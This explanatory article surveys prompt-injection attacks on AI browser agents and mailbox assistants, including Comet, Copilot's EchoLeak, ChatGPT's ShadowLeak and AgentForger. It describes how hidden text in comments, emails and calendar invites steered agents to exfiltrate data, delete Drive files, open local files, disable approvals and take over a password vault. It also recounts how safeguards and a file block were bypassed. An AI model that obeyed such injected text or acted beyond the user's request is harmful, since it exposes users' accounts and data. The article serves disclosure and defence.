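# Zero-click attacks on AI agents that browse with the user's logged-in sessions

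## How browser agents work and what zero-click means

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web content and clicks, types and navigates in a browser for a user. To book a flight, for example, it opens the airline's site, fills in the forms and presses the buttons. An *agentic browser* is a browser with a browser agent built in or added through an extension. Perplexity, an AI search company, announced its agentic browser Comet in July 2025. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas that October, and Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome, an extension that brings its Claude models into Google's browser.

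These agents commonly work in the user's own browser, already logged in to email, shops, banks and workplace systems. An attacker who can put text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a calendar entry, may therefore be able to direct what the agent does on those sites. An attack that needs no click or approval from the victim is called a *zero-click attack*. Companies that sell security products ran most of the public demonstrations in 2025 and 2026. A demonstration shows that an attack worked on one version of a product, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used the attack on a real victim.

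### The agent's loop

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after it replies, a browser agent runs in a loop. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) divides this loop into sensing, planning and acting. The paper relies on Browser Use, a popular open-source agent, because the makers of most commercial agents do not publish how theirs work.

When a user asks a browser agent to find the price of a two-year warranty on Amazon, software around the model captures the current state of the page and passes it to the model, along with the request and a record of the steps so far. The model outputs an action from a fixed list: go to an address, enter text in a field, submit a form, or extract content from the page. The software parses that output and has the browser carry out the action. A new page loads, the software captures it, and the model chooses the next action.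 This continues until the task is complete, and nothing in the loop itself requires a human between steps.

The captured "state" can take two forms, one of which is text. The simplest text is the page's own code, but in *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025), the founder of a browser-agent company called FillApp, found it far too long for practical use. In one example, a single form field for a weight in kilograms took up more than a hundred lines. Many agents instead read the accessibility tree, a condensed description of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. The tree describes the same field in a few lines and gives it a reference number, which the model uses to specify where to type.

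The other form is a screenshot, and a vision model picks where to click on it. Screenshots show layout clearly, but small targets are hard to make out. In October 2025, Vardanyan tested Atlas, which behaved like a screenshot-based agent, on a calendar widget with cells 24 pixels wide. Atlas sometimes took several minutes to select a date. Vardanyan's own agent combines both forms.

Whether an agent reads a page's code or a screenshot affects what an attacker can hide from the user. Text taken from the code can include words that never appear on the screen. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, an account of tests by the browser maker Brave, lists white text on a white background and HTML comments as ways to hide such words. Screenshots exclude some hidden text, but not all of it. Olejnik's *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers* describes an attack on Comet that used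 barely visible text inside an image. When the user took a screenshot and asked about it, Comet's text recognition extracted the words and the assistant treated them as instructions.

### One channel for instructions and content

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's task, the history of earlier steps and the text of the page. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell which instructions came from the user.

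Willison, a software developer, coined the term *prompt injection* by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a careless program runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent defense. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that natural language has no fixed structure against which a program could check the input.

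Developers can put markers around the page text and tell the model to treat everything between them only as data, as Reddy and Gujral recommend. But the markers are more text in the same sequence, and whether the model follows that instruction depends on its training. The markers are therefore a *soft boundary*, a limit that depends on a model's or classifier's judgement. A *hard boundary* is a limit that program code enforces regardless of the model's output. In *Agentic Browser Security*, an August 2025 note on Brave's tests, Willison (2025) wrote that nobody had yet shown a convincing way to make models separate trusted instructions from untrusted content.

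*Indirect prompt injection* exploits this gap. The attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker needs no access to the user's device or to the conversation with the assistant, because the agent fetches the text itself. Jailbreaking differs in that the person talking to the model tricks it into breaking its own rules.

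Injection does not work every time. The same model can respond differently to the same text, so one successful demonstration does not show how often an attack succeeds. Willison does not find this reassuring. Vendors advertise filters as catching 95 per cent of attacks, and he calls that rate a failing grade for web security. An attacker can rephrase the text and try again with almost no effort.

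The loop makes an attacker's text more dangerous than it would be for a model that only writes. The model chooses its next action from a sequence that now includes that text, and because the agent keeps its history, the text can still influence later steps after the browser has left the page. *Auto-follow* adds to the danger, because it means the agent opens links and carries out steps it finds in content without asking the user about each one. Asking before every step would make the agent slow and tiresome to use, and much of the product's appeal is that users don't have to handle those steps themselves.

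### Logins and the rules between websites

When a user logs in, the site gives the browser a *session cookie*, a value the browser sends with each later request to show that the user is logged in. Anyone who has the value can usually impersonate the user until it expires. Sites therefore limit its lifetime and can mark it so that scripts on a page cannot read it.

The *same-origin policy* is the browser rule that prevents code on one website from reading another website's data. Without it, a script on any forum could load the visitor's webmail in the background and copy the messages. Cross-origin resource sharing lets a site make exceptions by naming other sites that may read its responses.

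The same-origin policy restricts reading more than sending. A malicious page can still make the browser send a request to another site, and the browser may attach that site's cookie, so the request looks like the user's own. This is *cross-site request forgery*. Sites usually defend against it in three ways. They put an unpredictable secret in each form and reject submissions without it, which works because the attacker's page cannot read the secret. They set the cookie so that the browser withholds it from requests that begin on another site. They also check the header that the browser adds to identify the site where the request began.

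Some assistants reach a service such as Gmail through a *connector* instead of the browser's cookies. The connector uses an *access token*, a credential that the service issues once the user has approved the link. A token often allows only certain operations, such as reading mail but not sending it, while a session cookie generally allows everything the user can do on the site. The user can also revoke a token without changing a password.

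A *headless browser* is a browser that software runs without a visible window. It loads pages, executes their scripts and sends any cookies it holds, as an ordinary browser does. Mudryi and colleagues note that browser agents can use either kind. With a headless browser, the user has no window in which to notice the agent visiting a site unrelated to the task.

An attacker who steals a session cookie copies it from the victim's browser to another machine, then can explore the account by hand until the cookie expires or the site flags the new device. An attacker who steers a browser agent doesn't need to copy the cookie, because the agent's requests come from the victim's own browser, on the usual device, with the cookie attached. This is possible because of *session reuse*, in which the agent acts through the user's existing logins instead of an identity of its own. Hiding the cookie from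 scripts or tying it to one device gives no protection, since the cookie never leaves the victim's browser. However, the attacker's access is narrower than with a stolen cookie. It lasts only while the agent keeps following the attacker's instructions, and the attacker still needs a way to get any stolen data out.

Browser Use can replace passwords with placeholders before the text goes to the model's provider, then put the real values back just before the browser acts. The model never receives the password, but the agent can still type it into a form. Mudryi and colleagues warn that the substitution may insert unintended data.

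The defences against request forgery fail for a related reason. A steered agent opens the real webmail site and submits the form there, rather than sending a forged request from a malicious page. The form includes its secret, the browser attaches the cookie, and the request correctly lists the webmail site as its origin, so all three checks pass. Chaikin and Sahib conclude that the same-origin policy and cross-origin resource sharing become "effectively useless". More precisely, the browser still applies both rules to the code of web pages, but the agent carries text from one site to another through the model's input, where neither rule applies. Independent researchers have since tested how well particular agents keep sites apart.

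### Three grades of attack

People used the term "zero-click" for attacks on phones before they applied it to AI agents. The Israeli firm NSO Group used an exploit called FORCEDENTRY to install its Pegasus spyware without any key-press or tap from the phone's owner. The exploit became public in 2021. The term is less clear for agents, because people use an agent by asking it for something. Attacks on agents fall into three grades according to what the victim does.

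In a **no-action attack**, the victim only has to have the tool running or visit a page. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that Koi Security had found one in Anthropic's Chrome extension and named it ShadowPrompt. It combined two conventional software flaws. The extension accepted instructions from any subdomain of claude.ai, and one subdomain hosted a third-party CAPTCHA component with a bug that let outsiders run their own script there. Any website could therefore send Claude instructions as though the user had typed them. The text arrived through the channel meant for the user, so the model did not mistake page content for a command. Koi Security advised users to check that they had version 1.0.41 or later of the extension.

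In an **ordinary-task attack**, the victim gives the agent a routine task, such as summarising a page or going through the inbox, and the agent reads the attacker's text while doing it. The calendar-invite attack on Comet is an example. According to the security company Adversa AI, the user asks the agent to accept a meeting, and everything after that runs without further action from the user.

In a **one-click attack**, the victim clicks a link. Olejnik describes a link to Comet whose web address contains an instruction, so opening the link has the same effect as typing the instruction. The Cloud Security Alliance describes Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that also takes one click, after which the attacker's server sends further commands. Microsoft has confirmed a patch.

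Researchers usually apply "zero-click" both to attacks that need no user action and to attacks that begin when the user gives the agent an ordinary task. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the startup Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Fortune (2025) called it the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent and explained that the user need not click anything or interact with a message. Reddy and Gujral also call it zero-click, although they assume that the victim at least occasionally asks Copilot for something, such as a summary of recent emails. The attack proceeds only when such a request leads Copilot to the attacker's message. In an early variant, Copilot's answer contained a link, and the data leaked only if the user clicked it. In the final version, the answer contained an image that the application loaded automatically. Reddy and Gujral count only the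 final version as zero-click, so by "click" they mean a click on something the attacker supplied.

This usage is reasonable because the product is meant to be asked for summaries, and a person who asks for one has made no decision about the attacker's content and fallen for no lure. An attacker who sends enough emails can wait for the request. But the label obscures the attack's dependence on that request. If the victim never asks, or asks about something else, nothing happens, whereas the owner of a phone vulnerable to FORCEDENTRY could not avoid the attack this way. *AgentFlayer*, research by another security company, Zenity Labs, describes "0click" as "no user interaction", which, read literally, excludes every attack that waits for a request. The Cloud Security Alliance presents Reprompt as less demanding than EchoLeak because it requires no prompt from the user, although it does require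 a click.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws, includes a measure of the user interaction an attack requires. CERT/CC's *User Interaction* defines its three values. "None" means that the attack needs nothing from any human except the attacker. "Passive" covers limited and involuntary contact with the attacker's material, and "active" covers specific, conscious interaction with it or actions that undermine a protection. An ordinary-task attack cannot rate "none". "Passive" seems the best fit, though one could argue for "active" where the user deliberately points the agent at the page that holds the instructions. Visiting a web page also counts as interaction by this standard, so ShadowPrompt would probably rate "passive" too.

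"Zero-click" is now commonly used in a broad sense, for an attack that needs no click or approval from the victim, even if the victim gave the agent an ordinary task. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone what the victim had to ask for, or how likely anyone is to ask for it.

### Brave's demonstration on Comet

Brave's engineers found the attack on Comet, a rival browser made by Perplexity, while developing a comparable feature for Brave's own assistant, Leo. They ran the test themselves, and Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability two days after Brave reported it.

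The attacker hid instructions in a Reddit comment, behind a spoiler tag. A user opened the post in Comet and clicked the button to summarise the page. Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing the user's request from the page's content, and the model followed the instructions in the comment. The agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there. It then started a new Perplexity login with that address, bypassing the existing login, and Perplexity emailed the user a one-time password. The agent read the password in Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and posted it with the email address as a reply to the original comment. The attacker could then use both to take over the user's Perplexity account.

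The user clicked Comet's own summary button and did nothing more. This was an ordinary-task attack, though Chaikin and Sahib do not use the word "zero-click". The attacker did not need to control a website, since anyone can comment on Reddit.

The attack relied mainly on session reuse and auto-follow. A one-time password is supposed to prove that the person entering it can read a certain inbox, and the agent could read the inbox because the user could. The attacker never obtained a cookie or the Gmail password. Auto-follow let the agent visit an account page, a login form and a mailbox, and then publish a comment, all without checking with the user, even though summarising a Reddit thread requires no navigation. The same-origin policy did not apply because no code from Reddit accessed Gmail.

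Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity released a first fix on 27 July, but Brave found it incomplete a day later. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw had been fixed, and Brave published its account on 20 August. Brave later added that further testing had shown the fix was still incomplete. In its account, Brave does not mention any use of the attack against real victims.

Chaikin and Sahib propose, among other measures, that browsers clearly separate the user's instructions from page content when sending both to the model. Willison replied that nobody knows how to achieve this separation, and he expected that agentic browser extensions as a whole could not be made safe. Brave continued building its own. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that further disclosures had shown that the whole industry was at risk, and that OpenAI had adopted several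 of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

### Willison's three conditions

Two months before Brave published, Willison described three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI agent: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Sending the victim's data to a place the attacker controls is called *exfiltration*.

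Comet met all three conditions in Brave's test. The private data was in the Perplexity account and the Gmail inbox, the untrusted content was the Reddit comment, and the reply carried the data out. The theft would have failed if any one of these had been missing. The agent could not have read the code if it had been logged out of Gmail, and the code would have stayed in the browser if the agent had been unable to post or contact other sites.

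When Willison formulated the conditions, he was thinking of users who connect an assistant to tools from several makers and accidentally create the dangerous combination. A browser agent in a logged-in browser meets all the conditions from the start. The logins give it access to private data, the open web exposes it to untrusted content, and almost any action can send data out. Even loading a page can leak data, because a web address can contain a stolen value and the request delivers it to the server.

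Willison lists more than a dozen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browser agent Operator in February 2025, and notes that vendors usually fixed them by closing the route through which the data left. That works for a chat window, which can do without images from unknown servers, but a browser has to contact unknown servers to be useful. Chaikin and Sahib focus instead on access to private data, and ask whether an assistant needs to be able to open the user's email to summarise a Reddit discussion.

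The three conditions concern data theft, but an agent can also do harm through the actions it takes. If injected text leads it to make a payment from the user's bank account or delete the contents of a mailbox, the attacker doesn't need a way to send data out.

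## Email attacks on assistants with mailbox access

Anyone who knows a person's email address can put text in that person's inbox. Brave's attack on Comet required the victim to open a particular Reddit thread, but an assistant that reads the mailbox fetches the attacker's email even if the victim never opens it. Three security companies that sell protection for AI agents each demonstrated such an attack in 2025, and all three attacks worked while the assistant was doing an ordinary task for the user. Aim Security, whose research team now belongs to Cato Networks, used EchoLeak to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Radware used ShadowLeak to take data from a Gmail inbox through ChatGPT's research agent. Straiker got Comet to delete files from Google Drive.

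### EchoLeak and the question that fetches the email

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the organisation's data for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's input. It does not act on each email as it arrives. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), by the head of the team that found the flaw, describes the search as covering the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. A question about work can therefore bring a stranger's email and confidential documents into the model's input together.

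The attacker first needs Copilot to retrieve the email. Search systems like Copilot's commonly turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then select the passages closest to the question. A short email would match only questions on its own subject, so Aim's researchers sent a long one that touched on many routine workplace subjects, expecting Copilot to split it into passages that would match a wider range of questions. They were partly guessing, because Microsoft does not publish how Copilot's search works, but Copilot did retrieve the email when they asked about various topics. Ravia gives no retrieval rate. He says the attack does not depend on specific behaviour by the victim, but this is true only in the sense that the victim does not have to ask a particular question.

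Once the email was in the input, its instructions made the model pick out the most sensitive information there and put it in the address of an image, which the victim's browser then loaded. The attack got past a classifier meant to catch injected instructions, a filter on outside links and a restriction on where images could load from. Copilot also left the attacker's email out of the sources it cited. Reddy and Gujral point out that the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

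Ravia calls this a "scope violation", because an email from outside the organisation directed the model to data from inside it. He compares it to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to read files for it. The attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had fetched, so the data exposed depended partly on what the employee had asked about.

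Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares the two records and notes that both list the attack as needing no user interaction. Microsoft used version 3.1 of the severity scale, which allows only "none" or "required" for user interaction, with no "passive" option in between.

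### ShadowLeak and the agent that opens the address itself

Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that searches and reads for five to thirty minutes before writing a report. Users can connect it to Gmail so that the report also draws on their email. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which the attacker's email appeared to concern a staff restructuring but contained instructions that its formatting could hide from a human reader. The inbox also held a genuine-looking personnel message with an employee's name and home address. The user asked for research on that day's emails about a new employee. Deep Research read both messages, then sent the employee's details to the attacker's server by including them in a web address it opened.

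Deep Research used its browsing tool to send the data itself, whereas in the Copilot attack the victim's browser sent it when displaying Copilot's answer. This gave the attacker more choice of destination. ChatGPT limits the sites from which its answers can load images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open.

Getting the agent to open the address took several attempts. It refused the first versions of the email outright. With later versions, it either treated the address as suspicious and searched the web for it instead of visiting it, or visited it without the stolen details. The researchers worked out why each attempt had failed by reading the parts of the agent's reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. The final version succeeded every time in repeated tests, though Radware does not give the number of runs. Repeated trials against the live product were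 enough to get past OpenAI's safeguards. But because Radware wrote both the email and the user's request, the success rate does not measure how often a real user's request would trigger the attack.

### When the agent runs on the provider's servers

Deep Research runs on OpenAI's computers, so the user has no browser window to watch. In this attack, nothing from the attacker's server appeared on the user's screen.

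The victim's employer has the same difficulty. Companies often route staff web traffic through a gateway that inspects it, and install monitoring software on laptops. These tools can record that an employee is using ChatGPT, but not the request that carries the data away, because that request goes from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's. With EchoLeak, the victim's browser requested the image, so the company could have logged the request, even if it was easy to miss among normal Copilot traffic. After an attack like ShadowLeak, the provider holds the useful records, and a company that suspects a theft has to ask for them.

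Flaws in a centrally run service are easier to fix. Microsoft and OpenAI fixed these flaws on their own servers, so customers had nothing to install. But OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak without telling Radware, and only acknowledged the problem weeks later.

OpenAI's repair stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address it had found, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Zvika Babo, one of the ShadowLeak researchers, then found a way to get data out despite this restriction, in an attack Radware named ZombieAgent. It again took effect only when the user asked ChatGPT for help with Gmail. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* adds that variants could store the attacker's instructions in ChatGPT's memory or use the victim's inbox to spread further. OpenAI fixed the flaw without explaining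 how.

Stolen data may not have to travel to an outside website. In September 2026, TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reported a test by the security company Check Point. ChatGPT runs code for each account in a separate container, but containers for different accounts could all reach one internal OpenAI service and leave data there. Check Point used that service to pass a victim's Gmail data to an attacker's own ChatGPT session. The attack started with a prompt or shared conversation, not an email. A rule against contacting unknown websites would not have stopped it, because the data stayed inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI has since blocked this route.

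### Connectors compared with cookies

ShadowLeak and Straiker's attack both reached Gmail through a connector, although Comet, the browser in Straiker's attack, could also have used the user's logged-in Gmail page. Connectors generally rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant one service limited access to another without sharing a password. OAuth grants differ from cookies in what they permit, how long they last and how the user withdraws them.

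A connector's narrower permissions help most against unwanted changes, because a read-only connector cannot delete files, while an agent with the user's session cookie can. They help much less against theft. ShadowLeak needed only read access to the mailbox, and the agent's separate browsing tool sent the data out.

An agent in the user's browser can use a session cookie only until it expires, and only while the browser is running. A connector's access token is often valid for only an hour or so, but the connector commonly also holds a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without involving the user. The connector can therefore keep working for months, even when the user's computer is off.

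**Revocation.** A user who logs out of Gmail because an assistant has behaved strangely ends the browser session, but the assistant keeps its access through the connector. To remove that access, the user must disconnect Gmail in the assistant's settings or withdraw the permission in the Google account. Doing so doesn't affect other logins, but the user has to remember having granted the access.

### The Drive wiper and damage without theft

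In *From Inbox to Wipeout*, Rousseau (2025) describes a user who has connected Comet to Gmail and Google Drive and asks it to check the inbox and complete any recent organising tasks. One email, apparently from a colleague, asks for the Drive to be tidied, which includes deleting certain types of file and any files not in a folder. Comet had permission to delete files, and it followed the email's instructions, moving real files to the trash without asking for confirmation.

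Rousseau attributes much of the attack's success to the email's courteous tone and orderly list of steps, which she says made the agent less likely to object. She cites a study in which the politeness of a question changed the accuracy of ChatGPT-4o's answers, but acknowledges that the study did not involve agents. She publishes no comparison with a blunt email containing the same instructions, so it is unclear how much the tone mattered.

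The attack did not need a way to send data out, which is the third of Willison's conditions for data theft. The agent worked entirely within Google's services, using permissions the user had granted. Restrictions on images, links and unknown addresses, the kinds of fixes that followed EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, would not have prevented the deletions. Protection has to apply to the deletion itself, and Rousseau recommends that agents should need the user's confirmation each time they delete files in bulk, empty the trash or rename large numbers of files.

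The demonstrated attack did less damage than some of the coverage implied. The email targeted only some of the user's Drive files, and Comet put them in the trash, whereas The Hacker News (2025) described an attack that could wipe the entire Drive. Google Drive normally keeps trashed files for 30 days, so a user who noticed in time could restore them. An agent that also emptied the trash would do more lasting harm, and Rousseau warns that deletions could affect shared folders too.

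The Hacker News also wrote that the attack used no prompt injection, but Straiker calls it prompt injection in its own captions. Straiker is right, since the instructions came from an outsider's email. But the user had told Comet to carry out tasks it found in the inbox, which makes the attack harder to detect. Radware's preferred defence is to monitor whether an agent's actions match the user's goal. This has a reasonable chance of catching ShadowLeak, because writing a report does not require sending someone's home address to an unknown server. It could easily miss the wiper, because the user had asked for organising tasks and tidying the Drive is one. The monitor would also have to account for who sent the email and whether the user would take instructions from that person.

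### Scheduled tasks and AgentForger

The attackers described so far had to wait for the user to ask for something, but a scheduled task removes that wait. Suppose an employee sets up an agent to go through new email every morning and handle routine requests. If an attacker's message arrives overnight, the agent will read it in the next run without a new instruction from the employee. The attacker also no longer has to guess what the employee will ask, because the task is the same each time.

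OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes agents that organisations use through ChatGPT, which can run in the cloud on a schedule, use connected apps and ask for approval when needed. Scheduling makes approval harder, because an agent that runs while its owner is away must either wait for an answer or have permission in advance.

Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack on these agents in 2026 and named it AgentForger. The attacker sent the victim a link to ChatGPT's own website that contained instructions for the tool that builds agents. The tool carried out the instructions as soon as the victim opened the link, so the installation took one click and was not zero-click. The attack required the victim to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to workspace agents and have at least one connector already authorised. It was a cross-site request forgery, which typically triggers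 a single action, but in this case it created an agent that could go on acting.

The tool attached the victim's existing connectors to the new agent, and no consent screen appeared because the victim had already approved those connections. Actions such as sending mail required the user's approval by default, but the instructions that created the agent could also change that setting, and the tool turned off the requirement for Outlook. It also deployed the agent and set it to run on a schedule. Narrow permissions on individual connectors offered limited protection because the victim's ChatGPT login gave the attacker the use of several connectors at once.

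After that single click, the victim did not have to do anything else. Every five minutes, the agent checked the victim's mailbox for new instructions from the attacker, carried them out and emailed back the results. Zenity Labs used the agent to map the organisation's staff and projects, and to search email and shared files for sensitive documents. The agent found an acquisition term sheet, a list of employees with their pay, and passwords in Slack. It also sent colleagues a Teams message in the victim's name that led to a fake login page.

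AgentForger therefore demonstrates attacks through scheduled runs, but the attacker created the schedule. It does not demonstrate a stranger's email taking over a task that the user had scheduled, like the employee's morning run. ShadowLeak's method does not seem to require the user to type the request at the time of the attack, but Radware tested it only with a direct request.

### Fixes and evidence of use

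| Attack | Reported to the maker | Fixed | Made public | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Reddy and Gujral |
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | 18 September 2025 | Radware |
| Drive wiper | Not stated | No fix stated | 4 December 2025 | Rousseau |
| ZombieAgent | September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | Infosecurity Magazine; TechRadar |
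| AgentForger | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Zenity Labs; Zenity |

These are all demonstrations, with no real victim identified in any of the accounts. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak, which Microsoft could check because it runs the service. Zenity says there is no evidence that anyone exploited AgentForger, but it does not run ChatGPT and does not explain what evidence it examined. For the Drive wiper, Rousseau reports neither a fix nor a response from Perplexity.

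OpenAI has repaired the flaw, so the AgentForger link no longer works as Zenity demonstrated. The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026) reports that OpenAI will retire Agent Builder on 30 November 2026. It describes Agent Builder as a drag-and-drop canvas, but Zenity Labs attacked a conversational builder, so the retirement may concern a different product. The retirement is no reason to assume that OpenAI will discontinue scheduled workspace agents.

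## Perplexity Comet and the calendar invite

AgentForger began with a link that the victim had to click. Months earlier, the same company, Zenity Labs, had used a meeting invitation to lead Comet through a series of pages that the user neither opened nor approved. *PerplexedBrowser* describes how Comet finally read a file on the user's computer and sent its contents to the attacker. The attack depended on auto-follow throughout, because each page gave the agent its next step.

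A browser can open files on the computer it runs on as well as web pages. If the user types an address that begins with file://, the browser lists the folders on the disk and displays their files. Code from a website cannot read those files, so they normally open only when the user goes to them. Comet could also browse the disk, and did so when the researchers asked it directly, but nothing in the program limited this to when the user had asked.

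The researchers developed the attack using two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. They sent invitations from the first to the second, gave Comet various ordinary requests about them, and revised the text until the attack worked reliably. They don't report a success rate or the number of attempts. They describe this testing as noisy, which gives defenders a chance to notice it, but an attacker who has finished testing needs to send the real target only one invitation.

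### From the calendar to the disk

The invitation appeared to be for a job interview and gave plausible names, a time and an agenda. The attacker's instructions came after a long blank space in the description. A person would have had to open the description and scroll down to find them, but the agent processed all of it.

The user asked Comet to accept the meeting instead of pressing "Yes" themselves, so Comet had to work out how to accept it. According to the hidden text, the usual button was broken and guests had to accept through another website. The text also imitated the format Comet uses to list a page's buttons for its model and to pass the model reminders. Zenity Labs knew about the reminders because it had extracted Comet's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions.

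Normally, the user would also decide whether to leave the calendar for an unfamiliar website, but Comet opened the site without asking. It did so in the background, so the calendar stayed on the screen while the agent worked in a side panel. The invitation only had to send the agent to the site, which the attacker controlled and which held the rest of the instructions.

The site had a real button, labelled for accepting the meeting, that led to an address on the user's own disk. A user who pressed it would have seen a list of their folders and might have wondered what these had to do with a job interview, but Comet carried on. The site then presented searching the folders as a game, without mentioning passwords directly. The agent was now deciding whether a meeting justified looking through the disk, which folders to search, and which file to open. The file it found contained dummy credentials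 for the test.

Finally, the site directed the agent to turn the file's contents into a code and open a web address that included it. The attacker's server recorded the address when Comet loaded the page, so an ordinary page request disclosed the file without anyone deliberately attaching or uploading it. In one version of the attack, Comet displayed a warning, but only after the data had been sent. It displayed no warning in the version that ran entirely in the background.

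Zenity Labs calls this attack zero-click, although it depends on the user's request to Comet. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* reports that the user only has to accept the invite, but if the user pressed "Yes" in the calendar themselves, Comet would have no reason to read it.

### Intent collision

Zenity Labs calls it *intent collision* when an agent merges a user's harmless request and an attacker's instructions into a single plan.

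In an intent collision, the attacker keeps the user's task but changes what it seems to require, whereas in a crude injection the attacker tells the model to abandon the task and do something else. Comet was still accepting a meeting, and opening a website, searching the disk and loading a final page all looked like parts of that task, so none of them stood out as a reason to check with the user. The attack was also harder to notice afterwards because, as Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* describes, the agent still gave the user the response they expected.

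The term describes the result better than it explains the cause. The researchers gave false reasons for the steps, imitated Comet's internal formats, and worded the text so that safeguards were less likely to recognise it. They published no comparison with any of these techniques removed, so the demonstration does not show how much each contributed.

Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, told the press that this is "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems". If he is right, Perplexity cannot patch the merging itself and has to limit what the agent can reach afterward. The same researchers showed that the agent could reach the user's passwords as well as the user's files.

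### The unlocked password manager

In September 2025, Perplexity announced a partnership with the password manager 1Password that brought its extension to Comet. CyberInsider reported at the launch that the extension would fill in passwords while keeping sensitive data out of the AI's processing context. That assurance makes sense for autofill, where the extension enters a password in a site's login form. But 1Password also has a website where users can view and edit everything they have stored, and Comet could open it like any other site.

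Signing in to 1Password from a new device requires both the account password and a Secret Key, a code that the user's own device generates and that 1Password cannot recover. While the browser extension is unlocked, however, it automatically signs the user in to 1Password's website. Zenity Labs' second write-up titled *PerplexedBrowser* reports that the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default, during which an agent in the browser needed neither the password nor the Secret Key.

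The attack used the same kind of invitation and the same request from the user, but this time the invitation contained all the instructions. Comet opened the vault, searched for a login, opened the entry and revealed the masked password. It sent the username and password out in a web address, returned to the calendar and reported that it had completed the task. The user had unlocked the extension for their own convenience, but the agent now decided whether to open the vault and display a password there.

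The researchers then extended the attack to take over the whole 1Password account. Comet went to the account settings and changed the password to one the attacker had chosen. The 1Password extension filled in the current password, which the form required. After a password change, 1Password prompts the user to download an Emergency Kit with the details needed to recover the account. Comet took the email address and Secret Key from it. With those and the new password, the attacker could sign in as the owner.

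Two common login setups would have prevented the takeover. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, would have stopped the attacker from signing in with the new password alone. Under single sign-on, where an employer manages the login, the user could not have changed the password without an administrator's approval. Neither would have stopped Comet from reading entries in a vault that was already open.

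1Password investigated and concluded on 24 November 2025 that its product had no vulnerability. Hall and Sen (2026) explain in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* that the company reached this conclusion because the encryption and login had worked as designed and the assistant had done only what a signed-in user could do. They call the problem an ecosystem-level risk and note that the extension gives access to one item at a time and cannot export a whole vault. This limit would slow an agent stealing passwords one at a time, but it offers little protection against the takeover, after which the attacker can read every item.

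On 30 January 2026, 1Password announced an option to turn off automatic sign-in to its website. Users can also have the extension ask before it fills in a login, using a pop-up that Zenity Labs says the agent cannot see. The researchers say the attack would have failed if the user had chosen both settings. But users have to choose them, and 1Password kept automatic sign-in and the long unlock period as the defaults.

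Perplexity improved its detection of such injections, made Comet ask for confirmation more often, and let users bar the agent from sites they choose. Barring it from 1Password's site would have stopped the whole attack, but users have to add the site themselves. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, Perplexity's block on local files was on by default, while the protections for the password vault depended on users changing their settings.

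Whether this is 1Password's flaw depends on what unlocking the extension is supposed to mean. If it means a person is at the keyboard and wants to use their passwords, giving an agent the same access goes beyond what the person agreed to. 1Password's integration with Anthropic's Claude is more restrictive. The agent has to request a credential, 1Password treats everything in the request as untrusted, and the user sees an authorisation prompt in the separate desktop app.

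1Password has also tightened automatic sign-in after another researcher, Guy Fischman, found that its extension trusted more of the company's web addresses than necessary. The extension now accepts sign-in requests only from the pages that handle them. This change would not have stopped Comet, which went to the genuine sign-in page.

### The file block and its bypasses

Zenity Labs reported the file attack on 22 October 2025. Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports, raised it to its highest severity a month later, and Perplexity acknowledged the flaw on 4 December. Perplexity released its first fix on 23 January 2026. It changed Comet's code to stop the agent from opening addresses beginning with file://, rather than relying on the model to refuse. Users could still open those addresses themselves.

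By 27 January, the researchers had bypassed the fix by reaching the same folders through an address with a different prefix. Perplexity started on another fix the same day and released it on 11 February. The researchers confirmed that it worked on 13 February, 114 days after their report. Zenity (2026) announced the flaws on 3 March.

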